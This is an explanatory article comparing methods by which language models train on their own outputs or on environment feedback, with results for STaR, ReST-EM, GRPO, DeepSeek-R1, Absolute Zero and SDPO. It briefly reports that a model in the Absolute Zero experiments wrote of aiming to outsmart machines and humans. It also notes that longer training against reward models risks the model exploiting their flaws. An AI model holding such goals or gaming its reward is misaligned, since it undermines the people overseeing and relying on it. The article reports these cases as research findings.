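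This explains how a model can improve without a better teacher, but the guarantee is narrow. It applies only to the training questions, so the model may not get better at answering new ones. It also assumes that the model learns from the whole filtered distribution, when in practice the model learns from a few samples.

Singh and colleagues tested that separately with PaLM 2, a family of Google models from 2023. They sampled 32 solutions to each of 7,500 MATH problems and 64 to each of 2,342 APPS problems. Accuracy on new MATH problems rose by 5.9 percentage points for a smaller model and 6.3 for the largest. On APPS the gains were 5.6 and 6.4 points.

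Training on the models' own solutions also worked better than training on human-written ones, even with one solution per question on the same roughly 5,000 questions. The researchers suspect that a model learns more easily from solutions that resemble what it already writes. But the smaller model learned more from the larger model's solutions than from its own, probably because the larger model had solved more of the questions. So a developer with a stronger teacher may still do better with distillation.

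Unlike ReST, ReST-EM goes back to the base model in each round and fine-tunes it on the newest solutions. This made little difference on APPS but gave much better results on HumanEval, the programming problems from the Codex-S experiment, which weren't part of the training.

### When every attempt fails

If the model always gets a question wrong, the filter rejects every attempt, and the question adds nothing to the training set. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had already run into this problem with *STaR*, an earlier version of the loop. STaR gives the model a few worked examples, about ten in most of the experiments, and asks it to write step-by-step reasoning, called a rationale, before each answer. The model attempts each question once, and if its final answer matches the answer key, the rationale goes into the training set.

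When the model gets a question wrong, STaR gives it the correct answer as a hint and has it generate a rationale that leads to that answer, a step called rationalization. For example, one question is where you put your grapes just before checking out, and the options include a fruit market and a grocery cart. Given the answer "grocery cart", the model only has to explain why it is correct. STaR then leaves the hint out of the training example so that the model learns to produce the rationale without it.

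The table shows results in percent for GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. CommonsenseQA has everyday questions with five answer options, and GSM8K has grade-school math word problems.

| Training | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| None, with worked examples in the prompt | 36.6 | 3.1 |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers without rationales | 60.0 | 5.8 |
| STaR without rationalization | 68.8 | 10.1 |
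| STaR with rationalization | 72.5 | 10.7 |

On CommonsenseQA, STaR nearly matched the 73.0% scored by a version of GPT-3 that was 30 times larger and fine-tuned to answer directly. Rationalization helped most with addition, where a single round raised GPT-J's accuracy on two-digit numbers from less than 1% to 32%. It helped much less on GSM8K, where it supplied rationales for only 0.5% of the training questions. The model still needs some ability to begin with. GPT-2, which is smaller than GPT-J, couldn't get started even on arithmetic.

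Hints also make it easier to reach a correct answer by bad reasoning. Even without hints, a model that guesses at random on a five-option question has an 83% chance of being right at least once in eight tries, although none of the reasoning is worth learning. Singh and colleagues found that rationalization produced many more solutions with correct answers but incorrect reasoning. Zelikman and colleagues had a similar problem when they sampled at higher temperatures, including 0.7, which produced worse models. Singh and colleagues used 0.7 successfully, perhaps because PaLM 2 was a much stronger model and more of its correct answers came from sound reasoning.

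*Re-ReST* (Dou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses failed attempts in another way, by training a second model, the reflector, to correct them. The reflector starts from the same base model as the student, so it isn't a stronger teacher. It reads the failed attempt and the feedback, such as an error message from a program, and writes a new version, which enters the training set only if it succeeds.

On the household tasks of ALFWorld, the student alone solved 11.2% of the training tasks, and the reflector raised this to 48.0%. The student's success rate on new tasks was 8.9% before training, 37.3% after ordinary self-training and 51.4% with the reflector's corrections. The benefit was smaller on HotpotQA, where a model must combine facts from several Wikipedia articles. The three scores there were 20.0%, 27.6% and 29.6%. Dou and colleagues also tried giving the student up to six attempts at each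 HotpotQA question without a reflector. It solved more of the training questions, but its score levelled off below the score with the reflector.

*ReST-RL* (Zhoubian, Zhang and Tang, 2025) instead has the model start partway through a solution that did well. Suppose a program requires two difficult steps, and the model gets each right 5% of the time. It succeeds 0.25% of the time from the beginning, but 5% if the first step is already in place. The chance of at least one success in eight attempts rises from 2% to 34%. ReST-RL first samples solutions and drops problems whose solutions all get similar rewards. For each remaining problem, it takes opening lines from the best solution. The model then writes new endings and learns from them through GRPO.

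After two rounds, this raised the average score of Qwen3-8B on six programming tests from 50.3% to 65.5%. GRPO alone reached 59.0%, and a version of ReST-EM with a different training loss reached 52.6%. In a shorter experiment on one of these tests, GRPO scored 18.0%, filtering alone 19.3%, partial solutions alone 19.0% and the combination 20.7%, so both changes seem to help a little. The method still needs at least one solution that did reasonably well. Such a solution is easier to find because the reward is based on the share of unit tests a program passes, so partly correct programs get some credit.

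### Demonstrations in place of a scorer

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, removed the scorer altogether. Their method, SPIN, needs a demonstration for every prompt, meaning an example of a good response. It assumes that the demonstration y is better than the model's own response y′, and trains a new version of the model to favour y over y′ more strongly than the old version did. The loss is

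log(1 + exp(−m)), with m = λ × [ log( p_new(y) / p_old(y) ) − log( p_new(y′) / p_old(y′) ) ]

where λ is a positive constant. At the start, the new and old models are the same, so m is 0 and the loss is about 0.69. If λ is 1 and training makes the demonstration twice as likely and the model's own response half as likely, m rises to 1.39 and the loss falls to 0.22. The new model then writes the responses for the next round.

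SPIN raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average on six benchmarks from 58.14 to 63.16. The first round added 2.66 points, the second 1.32, and the last two together about 1. Shrinking gains are expected, because Chen, Deng and colleagues proved that training can stop only when the model's responses have the same distribution as the demonstrations. They acknowledge that this limits the model's performance.

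The SPIN paper describes its demonstrations as human data, but they come from UltraChat, a collection of dialogues produced with OpenAI's models. This makes the experiment closer to distillation than the paper suggests. However, the model had already trained on these dialogues, and further ordinary fine-tuning on them added less than one point, so SPIN did get more out of the same data.

### What each version assumes

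| Method | What identifies the better answers | What must already exist |
|---|---|---|
| ReST | A reward model | Human judgements to train it on, and human translations to start from |
| ReST-EM | An answer key or unit tests | Problems with answers or tests, and a few worked examples |
| STaR | An answer key | Questions with answers, and a few worked examples |
| Re-ReST | An answer key, unit tests or a report of success, depending on the task | Tasks with such a check, and a second model to correct failures |
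| ReST-RL | Unit tests | Programming problems with tests |
| SPIN | The assumption that demonstrations are better | A demonstration for every prompt |

Xu and colleagues wrote that ReST and ReST-EM "heavily rely on a strong reward model". That is a fair description of ReST, which had no other way to judge a translation, and its human ratings show what happens when the reward model isn't strong enough. It doesn't fit the ReST-EM experiments, which used no reward model, although Singh and colleagues say a learned one could replace their checks. It wouldn't fit STaR either, but Xu and colleagues don't apply it to STaR, which they discuss separately. In their own experiments, they connect STaR to an environment and group it with their own method.

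These methods all rely on a check that someone has made reliable. An answer key avoids the weaknesses of a learned reward model, but someone had to write the problems and solve them. Xu and colleagues' method also depends on known answers in mathematics, so it has more in common with ReST-EM than their criticism implies.

Some later versions replace part of this supervision with a model's judgement. *ReST meets ReAct* uses feedback from an AI model to improve an agent that looks up information, and self-rewarding models score their own responses. *ReST-MCTS* (2024) trains a reward model to score individual reasoning steps, using data from its own search through possible solutions. However, its tests were in mathematics and did not show that it works on tasks without known answers.

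### Why the gains shrink

Easy questions produce more correct solutions, so they dominate the training set. With 32 attempts, a question the model gets right 90% of the time yields about 29 correct solutions, while one it gets right 5% of the time yields one or two. In the EM derivation, the probabilities in q add up to 1 for every question, so each solved question has the same weight. In training, each correct solution counts once, so the easy question has 18 times the weight of the hard one. Singh and colleagues reduced this imbalance by keeping at most ten solutions per question, but in this example the easy question would still have about six times the weight.

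*Counteracting Matthew Effect in Self-Improvement of LVLMs through Head-Tail Re-balancing* (2025) measured the effect in models that handle both images and text. The original questions were spread evenly across difficulty levels, but in the data the model generated for itself, the easiest level made up 51.1% and the hardest was almost absent. The model also often abbreviated its reasoning, and some answers gave only a conclusion. Drawing more samples improved the first round but made almost no difference in later rounds.

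Diversity can fall for a related reason. In the earlier example, the model gave one of its two correct solutions 5% of the time. If it makes eight attempts, there is a 66% chance that none of them gives that solution, and the model then trains only on the other one. This probably makes the rarer solution even rarer in the next round. STaR makes only one attempt at each question, so it can never keep more than one solution per question in a round.

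ReST-EM caused only a small measured loss of diversity. Training improved the largest PaLM 2 model's pass@k for every k that Singh and colleagues tested, though the gain was usually largest at k = 1. Training also raised accuracy from 44.0% to 48.8% when they took the most common of 64 answers to each MATH problem. This gain of 4.8 points is smaller than the 6.3-point gain for a single answer, as we would expect if voting already provides some of the benefit of training.

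More rounds help for a while. The largest PaLM 2 model scored 41.0% on MATH after two rounds and 41.9% after three, while a single round with three times as many samples gave 40.3%. On APPS, which has only about a third as many training problems as MATH, the second round made the model worse. Its accuracy on the training problems kept rising, so Singh and colleagues suspect that it was overfitting, learning the particular problems instead of getting better at programming.

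Other researchers have found similar limits:

- *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling* (2024) tested four models and found that progress stopped after the third round.
- In Xu and colleagues' mathematics experiments, all the methods they compared with their own had levelled off by the sixth round.
- *Better, Faster* (2026) ran five rounds of STaR and ReST-EM with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on medical exam questions. Accuracy rose at first and then fell under both methods. A version that collected more of the difficult questions kept improving, but by less each time.

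The difficulty of the questions also matters. *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* (2026) compared sets of questions on which the model's initial accuracy ranged from 6% to 78%. Accuracy on new questions fell from round to round when the training questions were too easy, and became unstable and sometimes collapsed when they were too hard. Even between these extremes, accuracy often rose more slowly after the second round and levelled off well below 100%. More questions and more attempts per question both helped. Ordering the questions from easy to hard also helped, but models that started at 35% to 55% accuracy generally needed 2,000 to 3,000 questions before this order beat the ordinary one.

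A developer can also restore the balance by adding correct written solutions for the questions the model failed. *Mitigating Tail Narrowing* found that this reduced the decline in performance when the model had only one or two attempts at each question. But someone has to write those solutions, which is the kind of supervision that self-training was meant to replace.

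## How does a model learn from an environment instead of a teacher?

An environment is anything that runs a model's output and returns what happened, such as a web browser, a Python interpreter or a simulated shop. The result can contain facts that neither the model nor a teacher supplied. When a program crashes, for example, the interpreter may return the type of error, the line where it happened and the input that caused it. The model did not predict the crash when it wrote that line, and a teacher could have done so only by working through the code.

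Running a model's code shows what the code does, but not always whether it's right. If a program prints 42, someone still has to check that 42 answers the question, usually with an answer key or a set of tests.

### Run, refine and run again

Xu and colleagues call their method ENVISIONS. It applies to tasks where the model writes something a machine can execute: actions in a Chrome browser, Python programs for mathematics, or rules for a logic engine called Pyke. Each task x comes with a known correct output y, and one round goes as follows:

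1. The model writes K solutions to each task, with K set to 5.
2. The environment runs them. A solution gets b = 1 if its result matches y, and b = 0 otherwise.
3. The model reads each of its solutions and writes a refined version.
4. The environment runs the refined versions and scores them in the same way.
5. The algorithm keeps the better of each solution and its refinement, and adds it to a pool that carries over from round to round.
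6. The researchers fine-tune the original model on solutions from the pool, and the improved model starts the next round.

In step 5, a correct solution always beats an incorrect one. If both are correct or both are wrong, the algorithm compares the average log-probability that the model gives to the tokens of each solution:

r = (1 / |a|) × Σ log p(a_t | x, a_1, …, a_t₋₁)

Here a is the solution and |a| is its length in tokens. Suppose one solution has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, and another has two tokens with probability 0.6 each. Both have a total probability of 0.36, but their average log-probabilities per token are −0.34 and −0.51, so the first scores higher. Dividing by length stops the algorithm from favouring short solutions. The score measures only how natural a solution is for the model, so the algorithm never uses it to override the result of execution.

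Training uses two losses. The first is ordinary fine-tuning on correct solutions a⁺, with at most ten per task:

L₁ = −Σ log p(a⁺ | x)

The second uses pairs of a correct solution and an incorrect one, a⁻, with at most two pairs per task:

L₂ = −Σ log p(a⁺ | x, a⁻)

In L₂, the incorrect solution is part of the prompt. The model learns to write a correct program after reading the task and a failed attempt, which it needs to do in step 3. The total loss is L₁ + L₂.

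Xu and colleagues removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. Without L₂, the average score on eight tests fell by 3.1 points for a 7-billion-parameter model and 4.6 points for a 13-billion-parameter one. Choosing solutions at random instead of by log-probability lowered the averages by only 1.7 and 1.4 points. When they removed both L₂ and the refinement step, the larger model lost 2.2 points, less than when they removed only L₂. Refinement therefore seems to have hurt this model unless it also trained on the pairs, though a difference of this size could partly be chance. The smaller model averaged 58.7% when each round started from the original model, but 53.3% when each round continued from the previous round's model.

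The paper describes the method as needing no human-annotated symbolic data, meaning that people wrote no programs for the model to copy except one to three examples in the prompt. The method still needed the answer key mentioned earlier, which covered all 13,492 mathematics problems in each round.

### Reinforcement learning on checkable rewards

ENVISIONS collects a whole round of solutions before it retrains the model. Reinforcement learning updates the model after every batch of attempts. GRPO, introduced earlier, gives each of the G answers to a question an advantage,

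Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r₁, …, r_G) / (standard deviation of r₁, …, r_G)

where rᵢ is the reward for answer i. If one of four answers is correct, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is 0.43, so the correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If three of the four are correct, each correct answer gets 0.58 and the wrong one gets −1.73. The rarer outcome in a group has the larger effect.

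Every token in an answer shares that answer's advantage. For each token, training then increases

min( w × A, clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

where w is the token's new probability divided by its probability when the model sampled it, and clip keeps w between the two limits. With ε at 0.2, for instance, there is no further benefit in one update from making a good answer's token more than 20% likelier. GRPO also subtracts a penalty, β × KL, which grows as the model moves away from a reference copy of itself.

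A model learns nothing from a group of only wrong answers, because all the advantages are zero. With 16 answers per question, a model with a 10% success rate produces such a group about 19% of the time. At a 1% success rate, this rises to about 85%, so most of the computation is wasted.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) showed how much this can achieve with a strong enough starting model. The Chinese company DeepSeek created DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying GRPO to a base model with 671 billion parameters, without first fine-tuning it on written solutions. In each of 10,400 steps, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, and a program rewarded answers that were correct and kept to a required format. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor's. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7%.

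During training, the model's answers grew much longer. It began to check its work and try other approaches, and it suddenly used the word "wait" more often. DeepSeek hadn't trained it on examples of this behaviour. The reward depended only on the final result and the format, so any way of reasoning that led to more correct answers became more likely. But nothing rewarded readability, and the model sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one answer.

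No stronger model supervised this training, but people had prepared a lot of material for it. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning data included 26,000 mathematics problems with reference answers and 17,000 programming problems with test cases, as well as science and logic questions. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because their correctness was hard to determine. The original tests for some programming problems weren't public, so DeepSeek had an earlier model write candidate tests. DeepSeek then discarded tests that gave wrong results on known correct programs and selected ones that exposed flaws in incorrect programs.

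Other models may also have contributed indirectly. *DeepSeek-R1* says that some web pages in the pretraining data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. To test whether the method depended on this, DeepSeek applied it to Qwen2-Math-7B, released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's first reasoning model. The trained model scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME and 18.1% on the 2025 AIME, while the version fine-tuned by Qwen's developers scored 7.9% and 4.6%. So the gains don't require examples from reasoning models, though the experiment doesn't rule out help from text written by earlier chatbots.

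The starting model matters a great deal. DeepSeek first tried models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, but neither improved meaningfully on the AIME, and their answers became repetitive as they grew longer. Qwen2-Math-7B is no larger, but its developers had specialised it in mathematics.

### Problems the model writes itself

DeepSeek still needed tens of thousands of problems with answers. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had the model write the problems and used Python to compute the answers. Each problem consists of a program, an input and the output that the program produces. The model proposes a program and an input, and Python runs them to get the output. The model then has to work out one missing part:

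- In deduction, it predicts the output from the program and the input.
- In abduction, it finds an input that makes the program produce the given output. Any such input counts, because several may work.
- In induction, it writes a program from a description and half of a set of input-output pairs. Python tests the program on the full set, including the hidden half.

Python rejects a proposed problem if its program crashes, uses certain risky packages or gives different outputs when run twice. The researchers supplied only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged.

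The same model learns both to propose problems and to solve them. As solver, it gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer. As proposer, its reward depends on s, the share of solving attempts that succeed:

reward = 1 − s if 0 < s < 1, and 0 if s = 0 or s = 1

The proposer earns 0.875 for a problem solved in one of eight attempts, 0.125 for one solved in seven, and nothing for one solved in none. It therefore learns to write problems that are as hard as possible but still solvable, which also steers training away from groups where every attempt fails.

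The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, a model specialised in programming, and tested it on ordinary programming and mathematics benchmarks. Its average programming score rose from 56.6% to 61.6%. Its mathematics score rose from 23.9% to 39.1%, although this training used only code. Its overall average was 50.4%, compared with 48.6% for the best earlier model, which was trained on 57,000 selected mathematics problems. This 1.8-point lead is small, given that the average includes two AIME tests with only 30 problems each. The model answered each problem once, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points to a test's score.

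Larger coding models gained more. Their overall averages rose by 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters, 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion. Llama 3.1 8B started at 16.0% and gained 3.2 points. In earlier work, it gained 4.5 points from problems that people had selected.

Training the proposer mattered less than the variety of problems. Training only the solver and leaving the proposer to follow its prompt lowered the ordinary 7-billion-parameter model's average from 46.8% to 45.4%. The average fell to 43.8% when the proposer no longer saw past problems or instructions to write something different, and to 43.3% with only deduction problems.

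The "zero data" in the paper refers only to this stage of training. The models had already learned from huge amounts of human-written code. Python checks only the answers, not what the model writes before reaching them. The Llama model once wrote that its aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues conclude that such training still needs oversight.

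### Learning from the error message

A reward of 0 shows that a program failed but leaves out the rest of the error message. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck et al., 2026) proposes Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which uses the whole message. The model first attempts a problem. A copy of the model then receives the problem and the feedback, and computes the probability it would give each token of the original attempt. This copy acts as the teacher, with the same abilities as the student but more information.

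The loss is the reverse KL divergence from on-policy distillation, with the feedback f added to the teacher's prompt:

L = Σ_t KL( π(· | x, y_1, …, y_t₋₁) ‖ π(· | x, f, y_1, …, y_t₋₁) )

Here y is the student's attempt. Training treats the teacher's probabilities as fixed, since otherwise it could also reduce the loss by making the teacher ignore the feedback. The effect resembles GRPO with a separate advantage for every possible token v at each position:

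A(v) = log( teacher's probability for v / student's probability for v )

In one of the paper's examples, the student has to return the numbers from 1 to n and writes code that counts up to n + 1, because Python's counting function leaves out its upper limit. The feedback is "Don't include n". Suppose the student gave the "+" a probability of 0.9 and the teacher, after reading the feedback, gives it 0.2. The advantage is log(0.2 / 0.9), or −1.5, so training makes the "+" less likely. The rest of the code was fine, so its probabilities hardly change, whereas GRPO would have lowered the probability of every token.

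The feedback can also include a successful attempt at the same problem, if the model has produced one. Hübotter and colleagues found that such solutions complement the environment's output. After 60 training steps, Qwen3-8B reached 39.9% on programming problems with only the environment's output as feedback, 42.6% with only its own solutions, and 48.3% with both. The original model, which was the first teacher, scored 42.5% when it could read both kinds of feedback before answering. The student surpassed that score without seeing any feedback before it answered. This is possible because the teacher is a slowly updated copy of the student and improves along with it.

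### What SDPO's results measure

The main test used 131 recent problems from LiveCodeBench v6, a collection of programming contest problems. Qwen3-8B reached 48.8% with SDPO and 41.2% with GRPO. SDPO matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many attempts.

However, the researchers trained and tested the model on the same problems. They held back half of each problem's unit tests during training, but a program that passes one half usually passes the other. In *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?* (2026), Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment but reserved half of the problems for testing. The table shows the change in accuracy after 200 training steps, in percentage points.

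| Model | SDPO, training problems with unseen tests | SDPO, new problems | GRPO, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +18.4 | −2.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.2 | −0.5 | +4.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +16.7 | −9.9 | +2.6 |

SDPO taught the models to solve their training problems but didn't make them better at programming in general. It initially led GRPO on the training problems, but GRPO overtook it on both Qwen models after about 160 steps. So few problems are easy to memorise, and SDPO might do better with a larger collection. However, GRPO used the same training problems and still improved the models' results on new ones.

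The science results have a similar limit, although Hübotter and colleagues did use separate test questions. SDPO averaged 70.2% across science and tool use, compared with 66.6% for GRPO. Adhinarta and colleagues then tested each trained model on subjects it had not been trained on. After SDPO training on chemistry, Qwen3-8B scored 77.7% in chemistry, but its accuracy on the other subjects fell by an average of 16.6 points. After GRPO training, it scored 68.9% in chemistry and gained 1.6 points elsewhere.

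One way to understand the difference is to ask what an ideal teacher would do. Adhinarta and colleagues show that, on a single question, SDPO and reinforcement learning would change the model in the same direction if the teacher's probabilities were

π*(y) = π(y) × exp( R(y) / β ) / Z

where R is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, β is a positive constant, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the student is right 20% of the time and exp(1/β) is 4, this teacher is right 50% of the time. It makes all correct answers likelier by the same factor and leaves their style alone. As β shrinks, it approaches the filtered distribution in ReST-EM. A real teacher that has seen one particular solution is likely to favour answers that resemble it. On Qwen3 models, the researchers found that SDPO's updates followed the direction of higher reward on new problems less closely than GRPO's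 did, and often pointed away from it.

A teacher that knows the solution also writes with more confidence than the student can justify. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model 100 mathematics problems. Its answers averaged 13,054 tokens and contained about 180 expressions such as "wait" and "perhaps". When the prompt included a full solution, its answers averaged 1,873 tokens and contained about nine such expressions. Fine-tuning the model on 800 correct answers lowered its score on the 2024 AIME from 54.8% to 51.0% when the answers were written without the solution, and to 20.2% when they were written with it.

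Every answer in both training sets was correct, so the damage came from how the answers were written. A student that learns to answer as though it had seen the solution has fewer chances to notice its mistakes. In mathematics, Kim and colleagues found that SDPO made models worse when the teacher could read full solutions, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero became more accurate as its answers grew longer. SDPO's shorter answers, which Hübotter and colleagues treated as a gain in efficiency, may still be one on a narrow set of tasks like the chemistry questions.

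### Problems the model almost never solves

Training and testing on the same problem is legitimate when the aim is to solve that problem. Hübotter and colleagues tried this with nine very hard LiveCodeBench problems. For each problem, Qwen3-8B had less than a 3% chance of succeeding at least once in 64 attempts, which corresponds to fewer than one success in about 2,100 attempts. A group of 16 attempts would contain a success less than 1% of the time, so GRPO would almost never have anything to learn from. SDPO can learn from the error messages even when every attempt fails.

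The researchers trained a separate copy of the model on each problem. Within 2,750 attempts, SDPO found a solution in 53.2% of runs, compared with 41.5% for repeated sampling from the unchanged model and 35.6% for a long conversation in which the model read its past feedback. After 321 attempts, SDPO solved one problem that neither of the other methods solved. For most of the problems, the teacher's initial success rate was zero, so the first round of feedback wasn't enough to solve them, and the model improved through many small corrections instead.

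Nine problems are a small sample, and the researchers included only problems that at least one of the three methods eventually solved. The 53.2% is therefore weak evidence about very hard problems in general, but the comparison between methods is informative.

### Models that can't use the feedback

SDPO depends on the model's ability to interpret an error it reads about. It did only slightly better than GRPO with the smallest Qwen3 models, even on the training problems, and worse with Qwen2.5-1.5B. Combining the two methods' advantage estimates, with most of the weight on GRPO's, helped the smallest Qwen3 model but slightly hurt the larger ones.

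Models without instruction training can fail completely. *Rebellious Student* found that SDPO reduced Qwen3-8B-Base's mathematics score to zero within 20 steps. *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* (2026) reports a similar collapse and suggests that base models can't follow instructions well enough to interpret the feedback. The student would then be copying unreliable probabilities from the teacher.

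*I-SDPO* (2026) uses self-distillation only while all the sampled answers to a question fail, which is when rewards are least useful. Once some answers succeed, it uses rewards instead. With Qwen3-8B on science questions, its average accuracy was 4.6 points above SDPO's and 13.6 above GRPO's. The experiments covered only one model and one set of tests, so they don't show whether the method would also fix the poor results on new programming problems.

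### Predicting the environment's response

Sometimes an environment responds to each action but never reports whether the whole task succeeded. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters*, trained agents in this situation with a method called SELF. The agent acts, the environment responds, and the model learns from the response in two ways. As in SDPO, a copy that has read the response acts as the teacher for the action. The model also learns to predict the response from the action and everything that came before it. The loss for each action is

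L = 0.2 × L_predict + 1.0 × L_distill

where L_predict is the average of −log p over the tokens of the real response, and L_distill is the average KL divergence between student and teacher over the tokens of the action.

The researchers tested SELF on τ-bench Retail, which simulates customer service in a shop, and AppWorld, where agents write code to complete tasks across simulated apps. Neither test used tasks from the training. The table gives success rates in percent. On τ-bench, a task counts as solved if at least one of four attempts succeeds.

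| Training | τ-bench, 4B model | AppWorld, 4B model | τ-bench, 8B model | AppWorld, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2 | 16.7 | 35.7 | 22.6 |
| SDPO, without success reports | 30.4 | 20.2 | 36.8 | 25.0 |
| GRPO, with rewards | 33.3 | 28.6 | 39.1 | 32.1 |
| SELF, without success reports | 38.7 | 32.1 | 43.2 | 35.7 |

SELF beat GRPO by 3.5 to 5.4 points in all four cases, although only GRPO had rewards. Scores typically varied by one to two points between runs.

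Neither part of the loss achieved this alone. Self-distillation without prediction brought the 4-billion-parameter model to 29.4% on τ-bench. Prediction without self-distillation reduced it to 20.1%, below the untrained model, and on AppWorld the score fell from 16.7% to 5.5%. Learning to predict what an action will lead to evidently doesn't teach a model which action to choose. But prediction made the teacher much better at using feedback, raising the teacher's success rate on τ-bench from 30.1% to 46.7%.

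Surprisingly, self-distillation also improved prediction. On τ-bench, the model trained only to predict responses got 37% of them right, while the model trained on both prediction and self-distillation got 73%. This may be because each model learns from its own actions, and an agent that is getting worse at its tasks gathers less useful experience.

### What the environment has to provide

All these methods need a task whose output a machine can run many times with little compute. Programs, web pages and simulated shops fit this well, but essays and advice can't be run. To handle general requests like these, DeepSeek added reward models when it trained DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero. It used them only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training against them could lead the model to exploit their flaws.

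Most of the methods also need a reliable test of success. ENVISIONS and DeepSeek-R1-Zero depend on answers or tests that someone prepared in advance. Absolute Zero computes its answers by running programs, but this works only for questions about what a program does. Running a program can't establish in the same way whether it does what a customer wanted. Guo and colleagues trained without any test of success, but they still needed one afterwards to find out whether the training had worked.

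Finally, the model must either succeed sometimes or fail in a way it can learn from. GRPO can't start learning from a question until an attempt succeeds. SDPO and SELF can start from failures if the feedback contains useful information and the model can interpret it. If the model has never solved a task and every attempt returns only "wrong", SDPO and SELF also have almost nothing to learn from.

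## Which approach does best when they are compared directly?

No approach does best in every comparison. In the best-known comparisons, small models gained most from distillation, which trains them to copy a much stronger model, while models that learned from checked results did better on tasks where the teacher was little help. The ranking also depends on whether researchers count the computation used to train the teacher, because distillation appears to need very little when they leave it out.

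| | Distillation | Reinforced self-training | Learning from an environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger model | Yes | No | No |
| Reward model | No | Yes, for tasks like translation that have no single right answer | Usually not |
| Answer key | Optional, to filter the teacher's answers | Yes, for mathematics | Usually, to judge the result of running an output |
| Executable environment | No | Only to run unit tests on code | Yes |
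| Main cost | The teacher's answers or token scores, and the teacher's own training if nobody has paid for it | Many samples per question, and repeated training | Many samples per question, and running each one |
| What bounds it | Usually the teacher's ability, and how much of it the student can follow | The accuracy of the scorer, and whether the model ever succeeds | What the environment can check, and whether the model succeeds or can learn from its errors |

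The last two columns overlap. ReST-EM runs programs on unit tests, for example, so on programming problems it also learns from an environment.

### All three in one experiment

Xu and colleagues compared the approaches on LLaMA2-Chat, a chat model from 2023, at 7 and 13 billion parameters. Every model had to write outputs that ENVISIONS's three environments could run. The eight tests covered web tasks (one), mathematics (five) and logical reasoning (two). The models trained on four of these, and the other four were used only in the final evaluation.

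Besides ENVISIONS, the researchers tried four kinds of training:

- In distillation, GPT-4 or Claude-2 wrote one solution to each question, and the student trained on the solutions that gave correct answers.
- In self-rewarding, the model judged its own responses, after a warm-up on human-written data.
- SFT + DPO began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on solutions that the environment had marked correct. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then trained the model to favour the better of two solutions, with a loss much like SPIN's.
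- STaR used the environment's verdicts too, but trained only on correct solutions.

The table gives average scores in percent.

| Method | 7B web | 7B maths | 7B logic | 7B, all eight | 13B web | 13B maths | 13B logic | 13B, all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, with worked examples in the prompt | 51.1 | 14.4 | 41.1 | 25.7 | 60.0 | 32.3 | 43.7 | 38.6 |
| Distillation from GPT-4 | 81.1 | 51.1 | 41.6 | 52.5 | 80.2 | 57.4 | 42.4 | 56.5 |
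| Distillation from Claude-2 | 82.8 | 51.2 | 42.7 | 53.0 | 84.8 | 57.6 | 42.2 | 57.2 |
| Self-rewarding | 69.4 | 40.4 | 41.1 | 44.2 | 74.6 | 50.3 | 47.0 | 52.5 |
| SFT + DPO | 77.1 | 50.6 | 53.9 | 54.7 | 82.7 | 57.0 | 55.2 | 59.8 |
| STaR with the environment | 83.7 | 51.4 | 54.4 | 55.9 | 85.2 | 57.4 | 56.3 | 60.6 |
| ENVISIONS | 85.4 | 53.7 | 57.7 | 58.7 | 87.1 | 61.1 | 57.8 | 63.6 |

ENVISIONS had the highest score in 15 of the 16 combinations of test and model size. It raised the average score by 33.0 points for the smaller model and 25.0 for the larger one. The paper's text gives the smaller model's gain as 30.00%, which doesn't match its results table.

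ENVISIONS's lead over STaR depends on the training pairs of failed and correct solutions. Without them, its averages were below STaR's at both model sizes. Discarding solutions from earlier rounds also lowered its scores, by 2.0 and 2.3 points. But every version with a component removed still had a higher average than the distilled models, so no single component explains the lead over distillation.

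### Where the lead over distillation comes from

For the 7-billion-parameter model, ENVISIONS beat the better distilled student by an average of 5.7 points. About two thirds of that lead came from the two logic tests, where ENVISIONS was ahead by 16.7 and 13.5 points. On the other six tests, its average lead was only 2.5 points, and STaR scored about the same as distillation, at 56.8% against 56.5%.

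Several of the mathematics scores were nearly tied. ENVISIONS scored 19.0% on MATH, while the student of GPT-4 scored 18.8%. On GSM-Hard, a version of the grade-school problems with larger numbers, they scored 48.5% and 47.8%. On ASDiv, the student of Claude-2 was ahead by 0.05 points.

On logic, the distilled models did barely better than the untrained one, while all three methods that used the environment's feedback gained more than ten points. A likely explanation is that GPT-4 and Claude-2 wrote too few useful solutions for an unfamiliar logic engine. If so, the result is good evidence for learning from an environment when the available teachers can't do the task well, but much weaker evidence for doing so when they can.

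The teachers also had far fewer attempts. Xu and colleagues prompted them once per question because of the expense, whereas ENVISIONS generated five solutions and five refinements per round, or up to 100 attempts at each mathematics problem over ten rounds. A teacher with a 50% chance of solving each question on any one attempt would solve about 97% of the questions if given five attempts.

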